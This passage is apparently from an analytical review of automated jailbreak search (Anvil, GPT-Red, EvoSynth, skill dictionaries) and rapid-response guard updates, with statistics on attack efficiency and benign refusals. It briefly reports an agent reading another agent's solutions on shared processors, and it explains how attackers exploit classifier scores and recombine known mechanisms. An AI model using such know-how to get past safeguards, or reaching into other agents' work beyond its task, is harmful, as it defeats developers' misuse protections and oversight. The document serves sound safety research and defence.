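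The agents without the library could still use the internet. Opus 4.6 found another published method online and downloaded a second model that the method needed. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of the method it had. At one point it noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point. The experiment therefore compares agents given a prepared library with agents that had to look for earlier work themselves. Agents with no access to earlier work might have done even worse.

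The result is good evidence that agents of this kind build heavily on earlier methods, but it can't be put into the cost formula. A loss that is 18 times lower doesn't mean 18 times as many successes or 18 times fewer queries. Gradient search also can't be run on a commercial model whose internals are secret.

Evidence from black-box attacks is thinner. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers used an automated system to turn a weak universal jailbreak into an effective one. Without a comparison search that started from scratch, this example doesn't show how much time the weaker jailbreak saved.

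### Anvil against human testers

In November 2026 Anthropic announced Anvil, a system that uses its model Claude to look for ways past the company's own safeguards. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, summarises the results. Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, and each session adjusts its requests to the target's replies. Researchers can also give Anvil starting strategies. Anthropic wanted a faster method because it has only hours or days to test a model before release, while an attacker can spend weeks or months on it afterwards.

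The main comparison concerns classifiers that block dangerous biological information. Anthropic had already offered outside testers rewards for getting past them on eight questions. In one such programme, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic then ran Anvil on the same eight questions against three generations of classifier. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 of the 24 pairings of question and classifier, and tied in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that drew out substantial harmful information.

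The count of 23 out of 24 covers only eight questions, each counted three times. It also doesn't show how large the lead was. In the programme described above, people found nothing for half of the questions, and where that was the human result, any working jailbreak would have beaten it. A separate comparison gives some idea of quality. Anthropic compared the two best universal jailbreaks from its latest round of human testing with three from Anvil. Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case.

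Anthropic also tested whether Anvil could get protected models to carry out simulated cyberattacks. Outside experts tried 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model and reported success on 11. Anthropic required the protected model to do every step, so it rejected nine of those, leaving two, because the experts had used less protected models to write or run part of the attack. Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations, with first successes after 0.5 to 3.5 hours.

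The strict definition works for measuring one model's safeguards, but less well for comparing attackers, since a real attacker can use whatever models are available. Under the looser definition, the experts succeeded on half of the combinations they tried. Anvil still did better, but the gap is much smaller than the two against 24 under the strict definition.

In the same tests, most tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was about 28-fold. A safeguard that an attacker eventually gets past can still be useful if it forces the attacker to send that many more messages, especially if the developer can spot and block an account before it has sent thousands.

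A third comparison concerns hidden reasoning, which a model produces before its answer and the company doesn't show to users. Human experts sent about 102,200 requests before they first got a model to leak a substantial part of it. Anvil needed 435, or 1/235 as many.

That ratio is much less precise than it looks, because it compares one first success with another. If each side had a constant chance of success per request, one side would need more than 19 times as many requests as the other in about one comparison out of ten, even if the two chances were equal. An observed ratio of 235 therefore gives a 90% confidence interval for the true ratio of about 12 (235 ÷ 19) to about 4,500 (235 × 19). Anvil was almost certainly more efficient per request, but 235 is not a reliable estimate of how much more.

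Later in the same test, the human experts got their first substantial leak after about 102,200 requests. With the same number of requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks, an average of at most about 2,700 requests per success. The worst leaks the two sides found were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage here was in efficiency and coverage.

People and programs also have different reasons to save requests. The experts took over 27 hours to reach their first leak and averaged about one request per second, so they presumably sent most requests with scripts. Someone who works that way has little reason to limit the number of requests, and the experts might have needed far fewer if requests had been scarce.

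### Where Anvil's lead comes from

Known attacks are only one possible reason for Anvil's results. The expected wait for a success is 1/(p × r), where p is the chance that a request succeeds and r is the number of requests per hour. Seed examples, a stronger attacker model and better tools raise p. Parallel sessions that run day and night raise r.

A higher r could account for most of the reduction from weeks to a day or two. Testers who put in 430 hours over seven weeks worked about 60 hours a week in total, while a program can run hundreds of sessions without stopping. But a higher r can't explain why Anvil found more severe jailbreaks for the same number of requests, as 智东西 reports for the biological tests. It also can't explain the much smaller number of requests before the first reasoning leak. Those results must have come from better individual requests.

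Model strength accounts for some of that, since Anthropic found that Anvil generally got past more safeguards when it ran on a stronger Claude model. Tools probably account for some as well. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyber tasks, while Anthropic's previous best system completed 75. The older system could return to an earlier point in a conversation, but it had no tools for checking a classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies. If both systems ran on equally strong models, the tools the older one lacked explain most of the difference.

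A tool for checking scores also gives access that outside attackers rarely have. They usually learn only whether the safeguard blocked a request. With a score, an attacker can see whether a change brought the request closer to the threshold, so a failed attempt can still guide the next one. Anthropic says that giving government testers deeper access to its systems helped them find more sophisticated weaknesses. If the human testers in the Anvil comparisons had less access than Anvil, some of Anvil's lead came from that difference and would shrink for an outside attacker.

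Anthropic built a library of known attacks for repeated tests. It contains 79 sessions, each of which pairs a task with a strategy that had worked before. With this library, testing a safeguard against reasoning leaks takes three hours instead of about a day, and the test still ranks different versions of the safeguard in the same order. If the library had taken a week of continuous running to build (an invented figure), the saving of about 21 hours per test would have made up for that time after eight tests.

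Even this doesn't isolate the effect of the seeds. A shorter test may also involve fewer sessions or tasks, and it doesn't necessarily use fewer queries per success. Isolating the effect would require running Anvil with and without known strategies while keeping the model, the tools, the number of parallel sessions and the query budget the same. The comparisons with human testers changed several of these at once. They are strong evidence that the whole system searches faster than the people Anthropic hired, but they don't tell us much about how much of that speed comes from known attacks.

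Anthropic built both Anvil and the safeguards that Anvil attacked, and it decided which human successes counted. Much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic also had a target to meet, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reported in October that the biological result had let the company bring forward a goal planned for January 2027. But a company has no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily its own safeguards can be broken. An outside group could settle much of this by repeating the comparison with the same access, budget and definition of success for Anvil and the humans.

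### When attempts repeat each other

The formula 1/p assumes that attempts are independent. Attacker models often break this assumption by writing nearly the same prompt again, as PAIR's did in long searches. Suppose each of 100 attempts has a 5% chance of success, but they form ten groups of ten near-copies, and all the attempts in a group succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success falls from 99.4% to 40.1%, the same as for ten independent attempts.

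Seed examples can further narrow the range of attacks the attacker model tries, because they steer it towards ones that have already worked. If a safeguard blocks everything in that range, the search keeps failing however many queries remain. Zymet and colleagues see this as a general weakness of systems that develop their own strategies by trial and error. They note that even a system that stores its discoveries found only a few dozen new tactics over many trials.

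To detect repetition, a program needs a measure of how similar two attempts are. A common one is cosine similarity. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, a and b, that represents its meaning, and the program computes

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, which usually means that the texts are mostly unrelated. A lower average over all pairs of successful attacks means that the set is more varied.

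On Llama 3 70B, the average similarity was 0.262 for attacks based on random choice, 0.265 for the exploring chooser and 0.352 for the exploiting one. The exploring chooser found 77% more successes than random choice with almost no loss of variety. The exploiting chooser found far more, but they were more alike, increasingly so as the chooser concentrated on what worked.

The exploiting chooser mainly repeated goals rather than tactics. Against Mistral 7B, it still used about 480 different tactics for every 500 successes, close to the figure for random choice. Zymet and colleagues take this as a sign that the targets' safeguards blocked certain kinds of goal more than certain kinds of tactic. If so, a developer whose search drifts towards easy goals may learn more about which topics the safeguards miss than about new ways past them.

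Giving the attacker model more tactics to combine can restore some variety. With three tactics per attempt instead of one, the exploiting chooser had a third fewer successes on Llama 3.3 70B (3,711 instead of 5,579), but they covered 43% more goals (2,725 instead of 1,900). The average similarity between those goals also fell from 0.240 to 0.170, close to the 0.159 for random choice. Which version is better depends on whether the person running the search values repeated successes on the same goal.

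Cosine similarity compares what texts are about, so it can misjudge whether they work the same way. In the word game, a question about the code word's meaning and one about its spelling might share most of their wording but rely on different mechanisms. A single mechanism applied to fraud and then to medical advice could produce two texts with little in common. A search can therefore score well for variety by using one trick on many topics, even though fixing the underlying weakness would block all of those attacks.

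## When a generated attack counts as new

How new an attack is depends on its mechanism. A variant uses the mechanism of one known attack family with different wording or a different goal. A recombination joins mechanisms from two or more known families. An attack with a new mechanism gets the target to comply in a way that no known family does.

### Testing what makes an attack work

A tester can tell these apart by removing parts of an attack and measuring how often the rest still works. Suppose the tester recognises two known mechanisms, A and B, in a generated attack. The tester makes versions without A, without B and without both, and sends each to the same target for the same goals. The table gives invented success rates per attempt for three such attacks.

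| Version sent to the target | Variant of A | Recombination of A and B | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Without B | 29% | 6% | 28% |
| Without A | 2% | 5% | 29% |
| Without A and B | 1% | 1% | 27% |
| Plain harmful request | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the variant, B contributes nothing, because the attack works just as well without it. In the recombination, both mechanisms contribute, because removing either one eliminates most of the attack's success. The attack in the last column works almost as well without A or B, so something else in its text must be responsible.

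With 200 attempts per version, a gap between 30% and 6% is far too large to be chance, but one between 30% and 28% could easily be. Removing a part can also garble the text, which lowers the success rate whether or not the part mattered, so the tester should replace the part with neutral text.

A verdict of "new mechanism" is always provisional. Even after the tester rules out A and B, the attack may belong to another known family, or someone may later find a match in a forum post the tester never read. The tester should also check that the attack works with other wording and other goals, because a single phrase that happens to confuse one target is weak evidence of a new mechanism.

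### New to the attacker model, the literature or the defence

An attack is new to the attacker model if nothing like it appeared in the model's training data, its prompt or its attack library. Anyone running the attack generation can check the prompt and the library, but usually only the model's developer can check the training data. A text search will also miss paraphrases. This kind of novelty matters when judging whether language models can invent attacks.

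An attack is new to the literature if nobody has published it before. Checking this requires dated records, including papers, forum posts and competition entries.

An attack is new to a safeguard if the safeguard has not learned to block it. The tester can check this by running the attack along with known attacks from the same family. If the safeguard blocks the known attacks but not the new one, the difference between them is enough to get past it. If it blocks none of them, it is weak against the whole family.

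Whether a guard fails depends on whether the attack is new to that guard, not on whether it is new to the literature. A jailbreak from an old paper can defeat a guard that was never trained on anything similar. A guard that reads replies may stop an unpublished attack, because the harmful reply looks much the same whichever request produced it. Even a variant of a known attack can be new to a defence that has learned particular wordings. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPT-Red*, their paper on OpenAI's automated attacker, that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited training set and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. In this sense, the fixed disguises that almost always failed in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* were not new to either target model.

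### The argument that new jailbreaks reuse old parts

Some researchers think that most new jailbreaks are recombinations. If they are right, a defender might prepare for future attacks by studying past ones. The argument has four premises:

1. Attacks consist of separable parts, and these parts are what makes them work.
2. There are far fewer parts than attacks.
3. New attacks mostly use parts that earlier attacks already contained.
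4. A model that learns to resist the parts in enough combinations will also resist new combinations.

A new attack could consist entirely of old parts and still defeat a model trained on each part only separately. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Fifty parts make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, so a short list could supply more attacks than anyone could write out and train on one by one.

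Automated systems largely build new attacks from old ones. The coding agent of Gautam and colleagues combined at least two of its nine starting techniques in each new attack generator it wrote. The agents in *Claudini* did much better with 33 earlier methods than with one. The evolved attacks in *RedDarwin* (2026) keep an old mechanism, extend an old framework or merge mechanisms. But researchers gave all these systems old attacks to work from, so the reuse is hardly surprising. Evidence about jailbreaks in general has to include attacks that people devised.

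### Adversarial Déjà Vu

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument using attacks from 32 papers published over two years. It broke attacks into "skills", reusable tricks that roughly correspond to mechanisms. Language models first described the skills that each attack used. Many of these descriptions overlapped, so a program compressed them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills, and a language model gave each entry a readable description. Dabas and colleagues then tried to explain attacks outside the dictionary as combinations of a few earlier skills.

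The underlying technique is sparse dictionary learning. In its usual form, x is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of one text, and d₁ to d_K are lists of the same length that represent the dictionary's entries. The method looks for weights a₁ to a_K that make

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_K d_K

It chooses the weights that minimise

|x − (a₁d₁ + … + a_K d_K)|² + λ(|a₁| + … + |a_K|)

The first term measures how badly the combination fits. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so each text has only a few entries. A larger λ gives shorter combinations that fit less well.

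Dabas and colleagues found that a few earlier skills accounted well for unseen attacks. The fit improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills.

They also used the dictionary to train a model on many different combinations of the basic skills, rather than on isolated examples of known attacks. This made the model substantially more resistant to attacks it hadn't seen, including ones spread over several turns of conversation, and it still rarely refused benign requests. Adding more data without covering more skills did not have the same benefit.

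The training result is the stronger of the two pieces of evidence, because it measures a model's behavior rather than how well someone can describe an attack. The low benign refusal rate suggests that the model didn't just refuse more requests of every kind. The result supports the fourth premise as a tendency, but it doesn't show that a model trained this way resists every new combination, let alone an attack with a new mechanism.

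### Could the dictionary describe anything?

One objection to the dictionary result is that broad enough entries can describe any attack. Suppose a player in the word game asks what the code word rhymes with. This is a new mechanism if the dictionary's entries are "asks about meaning" and "asks about spelling", but a variant if there is an entry for "asks about a property of the word". The choice of entries doesn't affect whether a target that has learned to deflect questions about meaning and spelling will answer this one.

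The mathematics has the same weakness. If x contains m numbers, any m independent entries can reproduce it exactly, whatever it represents. Adding entries to a dictionary while keeping the old ones also can't make the best fit worse. So some of the steady improvement that Dabas and colleagues found would probably appear even if later attacks had little in common with earlier ones. Limiting each attack to a few entries helps, but an attack matched to a single, very vague entry would still meet that limit.

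A language model trained on recent papers may also use their ideas when it describes the skills in older attacks, so the older attacks appear to contain those ideas already. Using a model whose training ended before the later attacks appeared would avoid this problem.

A fair test would fix the dictionary, the number of entries allowed per attack and the standard for a good fit before the later attacks appear. Several results would then count against the argument:

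- The dictionary fits ordinary, harmless prompts about as well as it fits later jailbreaks. A good fit would then be no sign of reuse.
- Later attacks keep working after a tester removes every skill that the dictionary lists for them.
- A model trained on combinations of the listed skills resists fresh combinations of them but still gives in to later attacks.

The last result would be the most damaging, because it doesn't depend on anyone's description of an attack. One or two such attacks wouldn't refute a claim about most jailbreaks, but 30 out of 50 would.

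### Comparing attacks inside the model

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) compared jailbreak prompts by their activations, the numbers a model computes internally, rather than by written descriptions. They ran 1,494 prompts from 32 papers through Mistral 7B, which has weak safeguards, and recorded the activations from one middle layer at the end of each prompt. They then reduced each prompt's activations to two numbers and plotted the prompts. Prompts from different attack families often landed close together even when their wording had little in common.

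The map is suggestive, but it reduces each prompt to two numbers. Even 25 numbers kept only 73% of the variation in the activations, so prompts that look close on the map may be far apart in ways it doesn't show. The activations also come from the point where the model is about to comply or refuse, and two attacks could reach the same internal state in different ways. The shared state may be what matters to someone training that model, but it doesn't prove that the later attack borrowed its parts from the earlier one.

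Kang and colleagues also used the activations to choose training examples. Let z be the list of 25 numbers for a prompt. The method repeatedly adds the prompt that is farthest from everything chosen so far, meaning the prompt i with the largest value of

min over chosen prompts j of |zᵢ − zⱼ|

The same quantity could serve as a novelty score for a generated attack if known attacks replaced the chosen prompts. It needs no written dictionary, so there is no need to settle how broad an entry should be. But computing it requires access to the model's internals, and the score may differ between models. In separate experiments on mathematics, Kang and colleagues found that two models organised the same examples differently.

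They trained Mistral 7B on small sets of attacks chosen either this way or at random, plus a fixed set of ordinary instructions. The table gives the number of explicit refusals on two tests of about 2,000 adversarial prompts each. One was the public benchmark WildJailbreak, and the other consisted of the skill combinations that Dabas and colleagues built.

| Attacks in training | WildJailbreak: chosen for coverage | WildJailbreak: random | Skill combinations: chosen for coverage | Skill combinations: random |
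|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Choosing examples for coverage produced more refusals than choosing them at random at all six training sizes tested, on both benchmarks, but by at most 37. The number of examples mattered far more. Going from 50 to 100 random attacks raised refusals on the skill combinations from 169 to 905, while choosing those 100 for coverage added only 35 more. So the overlap inside the model helps only slightly in picking examples.

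After training on 100 attacks chosen for coverage, the model refused about 47% of the skill combinations and 25% of the WildJailbreak prompts, probably because the skill combinations resemble the training attacks more closely. If so, a test built from a known list of skills will overstate how well a model handles attacks from elsewhere. The two projects also share researchers and apparently use the same 32 papers, so the newer one doesn't independently confirm *Adversarial Déjà Vu*.

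### Strategies found by people and by Anvil

Anthropic compared Anvil with human testers on the range of their attacks as well as the severity. According to 智东西, researchers sampled records of both sides' attacks in the biological tests. Claude summarised how each attack worked and sorted the results into 54 strategy clusters.

| Who used the strategy | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Both | 30 |
| Human testers only | 18 |
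| Anvil only | 6 |

The human testers covered 48 of the 54 strategy clusters and Anvil covered 36. They shared 30 clusters, which is about 63% of the human testers' total and about 83% of Anvil's. By this count the human testers had the wider range, although Anvil found more severe jailbreaks on nearly every question.

Anvil seems to have done better mainly by carrying out familiar strategies well. Its attacks had the higher average score in 21 of the 30 shared clusters. If each side were equally likely to lead in each cluster, Anvil would lead in 21 or more about 2% of the time. The strategies that only Anvil used also had a higher median score (0.65) than those that only people used (0.38). That gap could reflect better ideas or more persistence with each idea. Having Anvil try the 18 human-only strategies would help distinguish between these explanations.

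All these counts depend on how Claude grouped the records. If five of the shared clusters each combined a human strategy and an Anvil strategy that were only loosely alike, splitting them would leave 25 shared clusters, 23 used only by people and 11 used only by Anvil. The number of Anvil-only clusters would nearly double without any change in the attacks. Claude also powers Anvil, so the same kind of model wrote Anvil's attacks and judged how they differed from the human ones. Repeating the grouping with another model and with human readers would show how much the counts change.

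A strategy missing from the sample may also be present in the full records. If a strategy appears in 1% of records, a sample of 100 will miss it about 37% of the time. The six Anvil-only clusters are, at most, strategies that these testers didn't use. They may be well known in the literature, or some may have come from the starting strategies that researchers can give Anvil.

### EvoSynth: new programs or new mechanisms?

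In *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier systems, including PAIR and the one in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, can only select, combine or refine known strategies. They say their own system, EvoSynth, invents new attack mechanisms. EvoSynth takes a harmful goal and produces a program that writes an attack's opening message. When an attack fails, EvoSynth can rewrite the program's code as well as the message.

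EvoSynth succeeded on an average of 95.9% of goals across seven targets, with up to 180 queries per goal. This is evidence that its attacks work, but a well-executed variant of a known attack can succeed as often as an attack with a new mechanism. Chen and colleagues also point to the variety of EvoSynth's attacks and the complexity of its programs, but neither is enough to show that an attack is new. Two programs can differ in every line and still produce attacks that work the same way, and a long program can apply a single known technique.

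EvoSynth also begins each attack by choosing a broad category. Chen and colleagues give the example of role-playing, which people were using long before EvoSynth. An attack in an old category can still contain a new mechanism, so the example doesn't disprove their claim. But EvoSynth runs on language models that were probably trained on text about jailbreaks, as Yuan and colleagues suspected of their designer model. To show that EvoSynth invents mechanisms, researchers would need to test its attacks with the known parts removed, and preferably also run the search with models trained before the closest published attacks appeared. For now, the evidence better supports the claim that EvoSynth writes new programs than the claim that it invents new mechanisms.

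### The dispute over GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that an early version of the company's automated attacker found a "novel class" of direct prompt injection attacks, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, so the user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reported that OpenAI's researchers had not seen this type of attack before.

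The magazine later added a note to the article because a second team, with no connection to OpenAI, said it had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time. The team calls its attack "chain-of-thought forgery". It was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find weaknesses in one of its open models. OpenAI responded that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first mentioned theirs in a blog post about the hackathon. OpenAI also updated its paper to acknowledge the team's work.

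The note doesn't name the team. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a participant's account by ndurner, singles out Charles Ye and Jasmine C.'s project on "CoT Forgery", which is probably the same work, judging by the name.

OpenAI's answer leaves the order of discovery uncertain. When the hackathon opened, Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported that entries were due by 26 August 2025. If the team's entry included the attack, they had it by then, regardless of when they first blogged about it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a date for GPT-Red's discovery. The company's researchers told MIT Technology Review that they had worked on the system for more than a year, so they could have found the attack first. Outsiders would need dated records of the search to check.

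Even if OpenAI found the attack first, that would not make it a new mechanism. OpenAI describes it as a class of direct prompt injection, so it is a variant in a dictionary with an entry that broad, but it may well be new in one with narrower entries. The near-simultaneous discovery is a small reason to think the attack was easy to find from what people already knew. It is also some evidence that an automated attacker can find attacks that skilled people find, whichever came first. If GPT-Red did find the attack before anyone had written about it, the model can't have copied it from a published description.

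The order of discovery makes no difference to the defence. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released before it began training models against GPT-Red's predecessors. They succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on attacks that GPT-Red generated.

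## Blocking a family of attacks after seeing one example

A developer who discovers a new jailbreak can block that exact text at once, but an attacker model can write variants of it within minutes. Rapid response aims to block the whole attack family. The developer accepts that some attacks will succeed, watches for those that do, and updates the safeguards before they cause much harm. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to building a safeguard that withstands every attack from the day it is released. They doubted that anyone could build such a safeguard soon, because attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest new defences within hours, and a decade of research on a similar problem in image recognition had made little progress.

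### From one jailbreak to an updated guard

The version that did best in their tests updates an input guard in six steps:

1. The developer obtains a jailbreak that has succeeded.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind it.
3. The same model writes new attacks that use this strategy for other harmful goals. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 per strategy, spread evenly across the goals.
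4. The developer adds an equal number of harmless requests.
5. The developer fine-tunes the guard to tell the attacks from the harmless requests.
6. The developer resets the guard's threshold so that the system refuses harmless requests no more often than before.

Jailbreak proliferation summarises the strategy and writes the variants. It resembles the automated attacks described earlier, but the defender wants variants that stay close to the original, whereas an attacker wants ones that get past a safeguard. Variants that cover many goals should teach the guard to recognise the strategy instead of one harmful topic. Peng and colleagues found that many variants had strayed from the original strategy or goal, but the method still worked.

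Let s(x) be the guard's estimate of the probability that request x is an attack, and let y be 1 for attacks and 0 for harmless requests. Fine-tuning a classifier normally minimises the average, over the training set, of

−y log s(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − s(x))

An attack the guard scores at 0.1 adds about 2.3 to this sum, and one it scores at 0.9 adds about 0.1. Training therefore changes the guard most in response to attacks it would have missed.

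The guard could also catch more attacks just by blocking more of everything, so the last step is to set its threshold to block as many harmless requests as the old system did. Suppose the old system refused 60 of 6,000 harmless requests. The developer ranks the new guard's scores for those requests and puts the threshold just below the 60th highest, so that the new guard also blocks 60. Peng and colleagues set the threshold using requests from the training set, and training had just lowered the guard's scores for those requests. That may be why the new system refused slightly more of the harmless requests in the tests than the old one did.

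### What one example per strategy achieved

To measure how well such updates work, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench. It uses six published black-box attack strategies, including PAIR and some that encode the request or approach it gradually over several conversation turns. Each strategy ran against three separate sets of 100 harmful goals. The first set supplied the examples shown to the defender, the second tested the defence on new attacks with the same strategies, and the third tested it on altered versions of each strategy that the defender had not seen. The alterations included a different encoding and a longer prompt.

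The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by Llama Guard 2, an open-weight classifier. A language model served as the judge. An attack succeeded only if it got past the guard and then drew a harmful reply from the target.

Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the altered versions, averaged over the three targets. These reductions are relative to the starting rate. If, hypothetically, half of all attacks had succeeded at first, 0.2% would still succeed with the same strategies and 3.2%, about 16 times as many, with the altered ones.

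The smaller of these rates reflects very few successes. If each strategy supplied one attack per goal, each target faced about 600 attacks per test, and a rate of 0.2% would mean roughly one success. The fine-tuned guard was also trained on all six strategies at once. The test therefore measures how well it blocks variants of families it was trained on, and doesn't show whether it would block a family with a new mechanism.

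The models and attacks in this experiment are now outdated. The result is still useful for comparing ways of updating a safeguard, but it isn't a good reason to expect a 99.6% reduction on a current system.

### How much the generated variants add

To check whether the original jailbreaks alone would work nearly as well, Peng and colleagues trained a guard on those examples, repeated until they filled a training set of the same size. With the two tests combined, about 12% of attacks got through this guard, compared with about 1.3% for a guard trained on 1,000 variants per strategy. Because the training sets were equally large, the ninefold difference comes from the variety of the attacks, not the amount of training.

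The number of variants mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote them. Peng and colleagues tried models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the fine-tuned guard's remaining failures by about 40%, and some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without access to a leading model, which is useful because some commercial models refuse to write jailbreaks even for a defender.

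### Five ways to update the safeguards

Fine-tuning was one of five defences in the benchmark. All five used the same generated variants.

| Defence | What the update changes | Same strategies | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | The guard itself | Largest reduction | Largest reduction, with a small loss |
| Regular expressions | A list of text patterns that the system blocks | More than 15-fold reduction | Much weaker |
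| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier that reads a numerical summary of each request | Some reduction | Much weaker |
| Examples for the guard | The guard's prompt, which shows it the five most similar known attacks | Some reduction | Somewhat weaker |
| Defence prompt | A reminder of the model's principles, added to the user's request | Some reduction | Sometimes better than on the same strategies |

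For each jailbreak and variant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches certain sequences of characters. A program then checked that the pattern matched the attack but none of a fixed set of harmless requests. If the pattern failed, the program returned the error and the model tried again, up to five times. The finished system blocked any request that matched at least one pattern.

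This worked well on the same strategies because attacks from one strategy often share phrases or formatting. It worked less well on altered attacks, which can keep the mechanism and change the text. In the word game, a pattern that blocks "what does the word mean" will miss a request to define the word. Generating more variants adds patterns, but each one still describes text that resembles the original. Adding variants roughly halved the attacks' success rate against regular expressions, but cut it to about a ninth against the fine-tuned guard.

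A long list of patterns can also block many harmless requests, even if each pattern rarely does. Suppose there are 6,000 patterns and each wrongly matches one harmless request in a million. If they all match different requests, the list blocks 0.6% of harmless traffic. But people can read the patterns and remove a bad one without retraining anything.

The defence prompt worked better than fine-tuning and regular expressions when there were no variants to learn from, but adding variants barely improved it. A developer could use a defence prompt in the first hours after a jailbreak is discovered and replace it once a fine-tuned guard is ready.

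All five defences raised the benign refusal rate somewhat, and guard fine-tuning raised it least. Peng and colleagues caution that this comparison may make fine-tuning look better than it is. The harmless requests in training and testing came from the same collection of real ChatGPT conversations, which Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen before fine-tuning. The guard may have partly learned to recognise requests from that collection.

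### Most of the requests a guard blocks are harmless

Even a small rise in the benign refusal rate affects many people, because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless. Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A guard that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests will stop 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are attacks.

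The table shows how this changes if the guard makes fewer mistakes on harmless requests and still catches 95% of attacks.

| Benign refusal rate | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 48.7% |

The 0.5% in the example is realistic. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes guards trained before release, an updated prototype raised refusals by 0.38%.

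Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends on what the attacks could do. If a lower threshold stops four more attacks per million requests and blocks 1,000 more harmless requests, it blocks 250 harmless requests for each extra attack it stops. That is not worthwhile if the attacks produce insults, but it probably is if they produce usable plans for a biological weapon.

Refusals of harmless requests also build up over repeated updates. If each response to a new jailbreak raised the benign refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points, twenty responses would raise it by one percentage point, or 10,000 more refusals per million harmless requests. Resetting the threshold after every update prevents this, but the guard then misses some attacks that a lower threshold would have caught.

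The overall rate of wrongly blocked requests can be low even when the rate for some users is high. If the 5,000 wrongly blocked requests all came from 20,000 harmless requests about biology, a quarter of the biology requests would be blocked, even though the overall rate is only 0.5%. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the share of advanced biology questions that the company's guard wrongly flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5% after a rapid-response update. Anthropic expected that training on additional harmless material about advanced biology would lower this rate.

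### Rapid response in deployed systems

Anthropic adopted rapid response in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against misuse for weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company planned to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, depending on how serious it was. Jailbreak proliferation was one of the planned methods.

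Building the new guard takes little of that time. In Anthropic's tests, building took 30 to 40 minutes and checking took another one to two hours. Deploying the guard could add days. The company estimated one to ten days for many adjustments to its classifiers, and weeks to months for attacks that require a new kind of defence.

The response time determines how often an attacker will find a working jailbreak. Let a jailbreak stay usable for D days, counting both the time before the developer notices it and the time needed to block it. If new jailbreaks appear at random, once every M days on average, the share of days on which at least one works is

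1 − e^(−D/M)

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. If D is five days, new ones can appear no more than about once every 48 days to stay within 10%, or once every 22 days to stay within 20%. If one appeared every week, a working jailbreak would be available about half the time, and the developer would have to cut D to about 18 hours to bring that down to 10%.

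Attackers and testers now search faster than they did when Anthropic made this estimate. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a case in April 2026 in which British government testers found a universal jailbreak for a leading model within six hours. Specialist testers with good access are not typical attackers, but a developer can't assume that new jailbreaks will keep appearing only about once a month.

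A public test of rapid response came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon reported a way past its safeguards. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

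The 18 days between the restriction and its removal included talks with the government, so they don't show how long the technical work took. The 99% figure is also narrower than the results from RapidResponseBench, because it applies only to the specific technique in the report. Anthropic gave no corresponding rate for altered versions.

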